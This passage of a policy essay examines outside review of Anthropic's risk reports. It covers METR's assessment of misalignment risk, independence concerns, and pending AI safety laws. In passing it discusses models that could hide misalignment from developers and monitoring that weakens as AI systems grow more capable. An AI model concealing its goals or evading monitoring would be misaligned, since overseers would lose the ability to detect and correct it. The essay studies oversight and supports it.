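Anthropic chooses the reviewers, after consulting the board and with the Trust's approval. The reviewers need incentives to be candid and experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, including how such tests can mislead. The reviewing organization, the reviewers and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't have a family member, partner or housemate who works there.

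Anthropic gives reviewers the report, redacting only what the law requires or what protects its legal rights. It can split the sections among several reviewers. It expects to spend some time answering their questions, but the policy doesn't entitle them to access the logs, test results or staff behind the report. In the worked case, reviewers could judge Anthropic's description of its log reader but could not test the log reader itself.

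Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. Those comments may arrive after the chief executive and the responsible officer have approved the report. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier. Reviewers can publish their disagreements, subject to confidentiality, but they can't block a model. The two executives normally make the final decision.

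Under the policy, at least 200 employees also see each report unredacted, and staff can report violations anonymously. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The review doesn't cover substantive outcomes, so Anthropic could pass it with a circular plan.

### METR's October review

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR whether Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment. They worked only from the internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. Its comments led to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

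Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk in July was low. They based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and less on alignment training and safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," so they could not rely much on the models having good goals. They could not rely heavily on monitoring either, because examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

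Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk. They had access only to a written report, so they couldn't independently check whether it left out incidents that Anthropic had missed. In May, METR (2026) had likewise accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February report on automated research, although it found the evidence inadequate.

The first of the eight claims in Anthropic's case is that the model lacks strong covert capabilities. According to Mowshowitz, the company acknowledges that if this claim is false, many of the others fail too. Several of them concern misalignment that Anthropic has not detected, and failing to detect misalignment is less reassuring when a model is good at hiding it.

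Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, a 1% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and a 50% chance that safeguards would fail to stop it. The overall risk is 0.05%. If a more capable model raised the chance that it could cause a catastrophe from 1% to 50%, the overall risk would be 2.5%, fifty times as high, even though its alignment and the safeguards were no worse. To bring the risk back to 0.05%, Anthropic would have to cut the safeguards' failure rate from 50% to 1%. These figures are invented, but they show how much an argument like this one can depend on the model's limited capability.

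Safeguards may get worse as models improve. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. If a safety claim relies on a model's limited capability, the auditor should therefore record what level of capability would invalidate it and what evidence the developer will have by then to replace it. If that evidence depends on better monitoring by AI, the auditor has to return to step 5.

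### Access since October

To fill in the last column of the table, auditors would need much better access than METR had for that review. Five days before METR published it, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. It had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

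METR's terms have improved as well. In its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Anthropic said it made the extensive redactions to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where they are relying on its judgment. Cotra wants evaluators to publish evidence partly because readers who see only a verdict can't tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

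Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the independence rules for accountants. Anthropic's conflict rules are narrower and wouldn't exclude a reviewer for having friends at the company or sharing a building with its staff.

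METR has twice called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which is some reason to doubt that these ties have made METR timid. Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, is harder to answer. Such an auditor can expose a circular plan but can't make the company change it, and could lose access after a damaging finding.

### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework has to cover thresholds, safeguards and the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers also can't make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. Outsiders can use the published framework in an audit, but the law doesn't require a developer to explain who will build each safeguard or to compare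 the framework with its plans for automated research, so outsiders have to look for the conflict themselves.

An auditor also needs to know which document the law applies to. Anthropic handles SB 53's requirements in compliance documents separate from its main policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin charges that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, an auditor could find a conflict between Anthropic's research plans and its main policy that California has no basis to act on under the compliance framework. The lack of binding provisions would matter for automated research because that research happens mostly inside the company.

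New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Outsiders could learn sooner that a safeguard has failed, but as with SB 53, they would still have to compare the framework with the plan themselves.

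Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit of compliance alone could miss a conflict between a developer's safety plan and its risk framework, because the developer can follow every rule in the framework until it needs a safeguard that only a forbidden model could build. An auditor who also asked where future safeguards would come from could find the problem earlier. The timing is tight, since OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher by March 2028.

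The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closer to requiring the information an auditor needs. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs its safety chapter must define tiers of risk, outline the safeguards it would need at each, and estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. From this, regulators could see whether a safeguard was likely to arrive after the capability, but they would still have to ask who or what was going to build the safeguard. The full framework goes to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary, so the regulator is better placed than an outsider to notice a conflict.

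Three major AI proposals were pending in Congress in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would find a conflict between a developer's safety plan and its risk framework only if it chose to look for one. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, which could force a developer to explain its safeguards, but perhaps only after the model had spent months doing research inside the company.

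The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the most likely of the three to expose a conflict in time. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could learn who or what was producing each safeguard. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which would provide the stopping rule that Anthropic's log goal lacks. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it immediately, they would begin around mid-2028.

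None of the three would override stronger state laws, but a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress would have replaced significant parts of state law, according to Calvin. Depending on its final wording, a federal law like that could cancel the Illinois audits before the first one takes place.
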